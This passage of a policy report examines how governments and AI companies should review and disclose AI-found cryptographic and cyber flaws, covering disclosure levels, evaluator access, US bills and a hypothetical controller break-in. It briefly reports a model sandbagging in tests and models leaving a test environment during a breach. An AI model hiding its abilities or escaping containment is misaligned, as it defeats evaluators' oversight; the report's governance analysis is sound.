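Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason not to publish an attack on cryptography in use. Unlike most software flaws, a weak algorithm remains a danger until everyone who uses it has replaced it. The two companies are bringing their own migration forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Most organizations have less money and fewer engineers, and Britain still expects them to upgrade only their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. If an attack had been published in December 2026, attackers could have used it for years before defenders replaced the algorithm.

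The government went further and tried to slow the research itself. According to VandeHei, at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They hadn't cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the results. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. If so, the government's voluntary review of new models has been much stricter than the public record shows.

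Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes that kind of pause (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepts that researchers may need to delay disclosure while others assess a threat and prepare for it, but she distinguishes this from slowing discovery. People trust cryptography because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it, and she argues that nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a handful of companies. The companies cited her in their joint statement resisting limits on their own research.

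Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells software for computing on encrypted data, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but her argument doesn't depend on it. A better objection is that even a temporary pause could be worthwhile. If only three companies can do this work, and a foreign agency might steal it, a year's delay would give many organizations time to upgrade. But a pause would also stop those companies from testing the post-quantum standards that organizations are now adopting. If ML-KEM has a serious flaw, finding it in 2027 would be far better than finding it in 2031.

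Given the same uncertainty, Eli Ben-Sasson, who runs the cryptography company StarkWare, wants systems that can switch algorithms without a complete rebuild (*Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, 2026). He also wants more use of hash-based methods, which rely on digital fingerprints of data. He has worked on these methods for years and has a stake in their success, but CIRG also recommends flexible systems and a wider choice of standards.

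### Objections to private knowledge

At the beginning of December, only people at two companies and in the US government understood the weaknesses, along with whichever British officials the NSA had told. In *The New Crypto Wars*, the industry analyst Dion Hinchcliffe (2026) objects to letting such an arrangement become "a permanent monopoly over discovery" and calls instead for faster defence, open foundations and accountable institutions. The companies haven't said when or under what conditions they would publish their methods. They have also withheld the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't check how promptly they told the government.

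The NSA's two jobs make this more troubling, because Americans and the foreigners it spies on use the same cryptography. The companies' statement doesn't mention the equities process. In the agency's favour, it warned the public and urged people to abandon vulnerable systems, which will make some of its spying harder. It gave no such warning about differential cryptanalysis. VandeHei, who broke the news of the requested pause, considers the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking".

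CIRG asks AI companies to share what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each. It does not ask for full publication. Negative results are valuable because people have to choose a replacement for an algorithm that fails, and a company that attacked five algorithms and broke one has also learned something about the other four. The amount of effort matters too, as the AES attack showed.

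Anthropic did some of this in November, when it reported which lattice systems had withstood its attacks. In December, a list of the types of public-key cryptography that had resisted attack would have identified the vulnerable one, because only a few types are in wide use. The companies could have given CIRG such a list in confidence, but the group would then have had to protect the secret from foreign intelligence services with no security staff of its own.

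### What separate discovery means for secrecy

The companies say their researchers found the weaknesses separately. The New York Times's sources, as relayed by AIAIAI.FYI, say that Anthropic made its finding in October and that OpenAI largely reproduced it in November. These accounts are compatible, but they don't establish whether OpenAI had heard that there was something to find. If it hadn't, two teams reached the same result within weeks of each other without help. If it had, that hint was enough for OpenAI to largely reproduce the result, and every well-equipped laboratory in the world has had a similar hint since the NSA's notice.

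In either case the secret probably won't last long. The secret behind DES lasted about 15 years, but very few people outside government studied ciphers then. If the chance of rediscovery is 50% a year, which is only a guess, a secret has about a 6% chance of lasting the four years until Britain's first deadline. The true rate depends on how many organizations have a strong enough model and how much computing power it takes to find the attack. Finding the attack on HAWK cost only about $100,000, but the December findings may have cost far more. A rival intelligence service may already have found the weakness.

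A short-lived secret can still be worth keeping if people use the time to upgrade. Separate discovery also provided some reassurance that the result was real, which matters when outsiders can't check it, but it weakened the companies' control over what happens next. A university or a Chinese company that finds the same weakness has made no agreement with the NSA and could publish at any time. Anyone waiting for the official details before upgrading might then learn the details on the same day as the attackers.

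Both companies are also strengthening their models' safeguards to stop users from developing new attacks on widely used cryptography. This should slow down people who rely on those models, though not a government or company that has its own. It may also hinder the independent experts everyone else depends on. CIRG's members used AI models to optimize Anthropic's lattice attack and estimate its cost. If the new safeguards block such work, these experts will need special access from the companies whose findings they are reviewing, or will have to use an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did when it investigated its break-in.

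## Proposals for a review procedure and for who should run it

Cryptographers outside the AI companies can review only the findings those companies choose to show them, and outsiders who test models for hacking ability face much the same limit. Researchers, companies and legislators have proposed rules to replace these private arrangements. Most of the proposals on what to disclose are fairly easy to adapt to cyber evaluations. Deciding who should be able to restrict a model is harder, because every candidate lacks something the job requires.

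### A ladder for disclosure

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure. The paper is about alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, so this report adds the cyber examples in the last column.

| Level | What the researcher releases | Possible use in a cyber evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Code, data, test procedure and overall results | Scores, computing budget and number of attempts |
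| Public with redactions | The same, without sensitive prompts, weights or attack details | An account of a break-in that leaves out the model's exact steps |
| Controlled access | Sensitive material, for vetted outsiders on agreed terms | An elicitation method, so that another institute can repeat the test |
| Delayed release | The fact that something is secret, and why; the material itself later | A flaw that the maker hasn't yet patched |

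Navaie compares this to the drug industry, where companies support their claims by publishing trial protocols and side effects but don't publish how to make the drug.

With only a ladder of restriction levels, a company could choose whichever level suited it, so Navaie adds a procedure in which a committee decides on each restriction. The committee includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert. Its members must write down who could misuse the material, how likely and how harmful that would be, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which level they chose, and when they will reconsider. They sign this record by name, and a public log lists the kinds of material they withheld. If someone challenges the decision, a second committee reviews it, and at least half of its members must be new to the case.

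The December announcement about cryptography would meet only part of this standard, because Anthropic and OpenAI set no date or condition for reconsidering their secrecy.

The procedure would need some changes for cyber work. The lead researcher helps decide whether to restrict their own results, which is a conflict of interest when their employer is about to sell the model. Cyber work would also need a deadline for the committee, which Navaie's description doesn't include.

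### What a test report should contain

A published score is hard to use if every tester reports different details. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a reporting checklist for sets of test questions about chemistry and biology, after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. Under the checklist, a report should state, among other things, which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, how they elicited its abilities, how many times they ran the test, and how well people did on it. It should also say what result would have changed the testers' conclusion, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

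McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly simple to extend the checklist to cybersecurity. That is probably true for multiple-choice questions, but a simulated network needs several additions:

- **Budget.** The report should give the limits on tokens, time and cost, and say whether the model was still making progress when it reached them.
- **Attempts.** It should give the result of every attempt and the cost per success.
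- **Conditions.** Readers need to know whether anyone was defending the network, what access the model started with, and whether anything went wrong in the setup, as it did in AISI's Zero Energy test.
- **Containment.** The report should say whether the model could reach the internet and whether it tried to leave the test environment.
- **Examples.** STREAM asks for a sample question and answer. In a hacking test the answer may be a working exploit, so the tester should use a retired task or wait for a patch.

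When a detail is too dangerous to publish, STREAM suggests giving it to an independent body such as AISI and printing that body's statement in the report. But the statement is worth little if the body had access to the model for only a few days.

### Time and access for outside evaluators

External evaluators often get only brief access to a model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 took four days.

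Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model prompts and reads its answers, which may be enough for a minor update. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and much more information about the developer's own tests. This level suits a model that is clearly more capable than the last one. White-box access lets the evaluator examine all of the model's internal activity and retrain the model. They would consider it for the largest jumps in ability, or when the decision to release depends on the result. They grade the length of access separately, from no access before release to more than 20 working days.

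Even black-box access for a cyber evaluation should include a version of the model without safeguards. Deeper access may become more important as models get better at hiding deliberate underperformance, as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's tests.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means. Before a test, a developer and a regulator could use the three levels to agree on what access is appropriate.

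### Ethics review for hacking agents

Academics also build AI agents for penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to try to break into its systems. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) suggests borrowing biology's system for dual-use research. Before researchers published a new security model, a review board would judge how much it could help attackers. If the model could sabotage critical infrastructure by itself, researchers would test it only in isolation and would not publish it openly.

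They also warn that, because copying an AI agent costs almost nothing, even an unoriginal improvement can be alarming if it makes attacks much cheaper. A journal referee would normally reject a paper on such an improvement as uninteresting, so a security board would have to use quite different criteria.

Happe and colleagues acknowledge that ethical traditions disagree about the remedy. One approach is to build limits into the tool, such as requiring a person to approve any harmful action. Supporters of full disclosure would rather publish the tool so that defenders can inspect and use it, but attackers can then remove the limits. A university board could weigh these arguments for its own researchers, but it has no authority over the companies that develop the strongest models.

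### Amodei's proposal

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (10 June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory outside testing of models above a computing threshold. He made the proposal two days before the export order against his company. Evaluators would assess the risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model or reverse its release. Amodei compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation of aircraft. The evaluator could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects.

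Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would have evaluators read the developer's unredacted risk report and publish their disagreements with it. To stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator, an agency could rate the evaluators and assign the top-rated ones at random.

The framework also offers several ways to limit the agency. One would bar it from acting on its own view of the risk and require it to show that the developer had skipped a required report, that the evaluator had lacked independence, time or access, or that an assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. Another would require it to ask a court for the remedy, with temporary measures available in an emergency. Either limit would have prevented the June order in the form Commerce issued it.

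Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* made that accusation, comparing the plan to drug companies designing an approval process that keeps out generics.

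Anthropic would limit the rules to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so most start-ups would be exempt. The rules would still cover a large developer of open-weight models, which might struggle to pass the test because it can't monitor users or withdraw a model after release. Anthropic would benefit if such a rival failed, which is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the test, though it doesn't make the test wrong.

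People also disagree about when to test. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the policy researcher Helen Toner warns that reviewers will be under pressure to finish quickly if they test a model just before release. A model can also leak, or someone inside the company can misuse it, before it goes on sale. She would rather assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. This seems better for testing hacking ability, because the Hugging Face breach involved a research model that OpenAI never planned to sell.

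The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed framework in which CAISI must test models before release but can't block them. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the rule would work only if CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. The institute thinks the government could do the testing faster and more independently than a new private industry, since there are only about five leading developers.

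### Bills in Congress and a law in Illinois

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an industry of licensed verifiers. The largest developers would hire verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department, who would report at least every six months on whether the developer was controlling catastrophic risks, including risks from its internal use of models. Commerce would have to write the rules through public notice and comment. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

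A verifier who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. The bill uses the same thresholds for a catastrophe as California's SB 53.

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would have to contain much more than the June letter to Anthropic. The secretary would have to describe the dangerous conduct, state the criteria for lifting the order, and explain any correction that would make the model acceptable. A final order would also need written findings with a factual basis. But the secretary could issue a provisional order on preliminary grounds, and wouldn't need the agreement of the department's AI security chief.

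Verifiers would have mixed incentives. The developer chooses and pays them, which encourages leniency, but they could lose their licence if they approved a model that turned out to be inadequately controlled. Losing the licence would be their main risk, because the bill protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply at a later stage, after something has gone wrong. It would require large companies to be able to shut down their models and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Congressman Ted Lieu's office announced the bill on 23 July in *Reps Lieu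 and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), two days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* presents the bill as a response to that breach, but the bill might not have covered it. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were taking a structured test. Homeland Security could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the models had left. But the bill attaches no such condition to "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a good argument that the breach was excluded.

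Both bills also use computing thresholds to decide which models to cover. The FRONTIER Act starts at 10^26 computing operations and the AI Kill Switch Act at $100 million worth of computing. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that such thresholds miss smaller, specialized systems and models trained more efficiently. The FRONTIER Act would make this problem worse over time because it lets Commerce raise the threshold but not lower it.

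Gupta and Reddie would instead define a weaponized system by its effects. A model that can produce exploits for unknown flaws would count, whatever its developer intended. This definition would cover the right models, but also the tools defenders use to find flaws in their own software, so a regulator would still have to decide which uses to restrict.

Neither bill has become law. Another bill, on safety reviews, stalled in the Senate on 29 September, the day six companies signed the voluntary White House accord. States have moved faster. In July, Illinois enacted SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. An annual audit could show whether a company had handled its dangerous results properly, but it would come too late to guide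 the decision about any single result.

### Comparing the possible decision-makers

| Who decides | Technical skill | Secret information | Conflict of interest | Speed | Accountability | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Best on its own model | Its own data, little intelligence | Severe, because it sells the model | Hours or days | Weak unless it publishes evidence | All its customers |
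| Independent expert panel | High | Only what others share | Members' jobs, investments and past work | Weeks | Good if it publishes votes and reasons | Can include foreign experts, but only advises |
| Public testing institute | High, but staff are scarce | Good if companies cooperate | Modest, though it needs their goodwill | Days or weeks | Answers to government and may publish | Through partner institutes |
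| Security agency | High, especially in hacking | Best | Severe, because it may want the capability | Days | Mostly behind closed doors | Allies, in confidence |
| Interagency board | Borrowed from its members | Good | Mixed, but members can object to one another | Weeks | Appeals within government | Little |
| Court or legislature | Low without expert help | Limited | Low for courts; lobbying affects legislatures | Months or years, except emergency rulings | Highest | Stops at the border |

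The developer and the security agency have the best information and the strongest reasons to misuse it. Neither should make the final decision, but excluding them from the review would lose the people who best understand the evidence.

Expert panels have fewer commercial interests, but they depend on what others show them, as NSABB and the Cryptography Incident Review Group do. A standing agreement could entitle a panel to see certain results.

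Public institutes are fairly good candidates to run the review. AISI has published findings less favorable to a developer's model than the developer's own figures. The institutes' obvious weakness is a lack of money and staff. Participants at roundtables held by FAS (2026) warned that private companies hold the most advanced AI capabilities, while under-resourced public bodies do most of the oversight. An institute that relies on voluntary access also has a reason to avoid offending the companies it tests.

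Courts and legislatures are too slow to make the first decision about a flaw, but they can set the rules and correct mistakes. The June order lasted only 18 days, so even a fast lawsuit might have ended without a ruling. For such orders, an expedited appeal matters more than a full trial two years later.

### One test result under three procedures

Suppose an outside evaluator with a US government grant is testing an unreleased American model. The model breaks into a common industrial controller, a small computer that operates pumps and valves, in 18 of 20 attempts. This result implies a true success rate of at least 68%, at the 95% confidence level. Water utilities and factories in 60 countries use the controller. Its German maker would need 60 days to write a patch, and many plants would install it only at their next annual shutdown.

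If the July 2026 biology policy applied, the evaluator would have to stop work at once and tell the funder within 24 hours. If the funder then sent the case to the federal board, the board would have 30 days to answer on its emergency track. It would advise on whether the work could continue, but nobody would have to tell the maker. If the evaluator waited for the board's answer before telling the maker, the patch would be ready about three months after the discovery.

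An equities-style board would decide whether to disclose the flaw and would place no restrictions on the model. Suppose the evaluator told CAISI, which submitted the flaw the same day. The NSA would notify the other agencies within one business day, and they would have five more to object. If they all agreed to disclose the flaw, the flawed product's maker should hear within another seven business days, or about two and a half weeks after the submission. A dispute could add seven business days of talks and up to a month's wait for a meeting, for a total of about two months. If the board voted to keep the flaw secret, it would not tell the maker and would review the case again a year later.

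An order like June's could arrive within a day or so. It would stop the developer's foreign employees, but not its American ones, from using the model. The controller's German engineers couldn't use the model to look for related flaws unless the developer got a licence. The order would not require anyone to tell them about the flaw they already had.

| Procedure | Who must be told, and when | What defenders learn | Who can appeal |
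|---|---|---|---|
| Biology-style review | The funder, within 24 hours | Nothing, unless the evaluator tells the maker or publishes | Nobody, under the policy |
| Equities-style board | Other agencies, within one business day; the maker in about two weeks to two months, if the board discloses | The flaw, or perhaps only how to protect themselves | The participating agencies |
| Order like that of June | The developer, at once | At most, that the government has restricted the model | Nobody within the department; the developer or its customers could sue on narrow grounds |

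A security researcher who found the same flaw would probably contact the maker on the first day, and the patch would be ready a month earlier than under the biology-style review. None of the three procedures requires the evaluator to contact the maker, but the evaluator could still do so unless the testing contract forbids it. Plants that patch once a year would stay exposed for months even after the patch was ready, so someone would also have to decide what the model may do in the meantime.

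Under the FRONTIER Act, if the evaluator were a licensed verifier and judged the danger imminent, the commerce secretary would learn of it within 72 hours and could restrict the model until most plants had patched their systems. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't apply, because the break-ins happened in a structured test.

### What experts expected from different release policies

Very little research compares the results of different release policies. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of GovAI, an AI governance research group, tried to estimate them for worms that spread between computers and destroy or encrypt data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. They concluded that the hardest step in such an attack is building an "elite exploit", which takes control of widely used software without the user doing anything.

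Between July 2025 and January 2026, a survey of cybersecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records drew 17 to 21 respondents in each round. When respondents imagined that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to build an elite exploit with three months of full-time work, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

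The researchers then asked about two alternatives to releasing an open-weight model with no safeguards. A developer could keep the model on its own servers and add safeguards, or it could give vetted defenders unrestricted access for four months before releasing the weights. The median respondent thought either would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Some expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers. Several doubted that four months was enough, and some thought the eventual open release would cancel much of the benefit.

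These are rough guesses by a small group, and they predate Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected AI to give hackers this much help in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, which Halstead and Righetti now consider conservative. The four-month scenario is still realistic, given how quickly open-weight models have been catching up.

### Objections and replies

Many defenders think any review will slow them down more than it slows attackers. The June order, which cut defenders off within hours, supports this view. Supporters of review can reply that delaying public release needn't delay defenders, because the maker of a flawed product can learn of the flaw on the first day and vetted users can have the model during the review. This arrangement works well for Microsoft but does little for a small hospital that isn't on anyone's list of trusted partners.

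Every added reviewer is another person who could leak. An evaluator given a model without safeguards has a hacking tool, and one who works for several developers may carry secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, records of everything an evaluator opens, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. These measures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. An online group had already gotten into Mythos Preview with the help of a contractor's access. Keeping the decision inside an intelligence agency wouldn't eliminate the risk either, as the theft of EternalBlue from the NSA showed.

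Agencies may also want the capability for themselves. The FRONTIER Act would do little about this, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. But an agency may be the only body that knows a foreign intelligence service is already using a flaw, so a board needs its evidence. One compromise is to let the agency advise but not vote, and to notify the maker of the flawed product automatically by a fixed date unless the board publicly records that it has delayed a case. Officials would object that even a count of delays reveals something. The US government has already published how many flaws it disclosed in 2023, so the dispute would be about how much more a count of delays reveals.

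The hardest objection to answer is foreign competition. An American review can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights, and a strict one might only send customers to that company. Britain hopes to help address this problem with a "Manchester Compact", which it will pursue while it chairs the G20 in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says the agreement would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. China and the United States both belong to the G20, but neither has to sign, and the compact is so far only a proposal.

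Even without an agreement, a national review can be useful if it gets flaws fixed. A patch for the German controller would protect a water plant from both Chinese and American models, while restricting the American model helps only until someone else releases one that can do the same.
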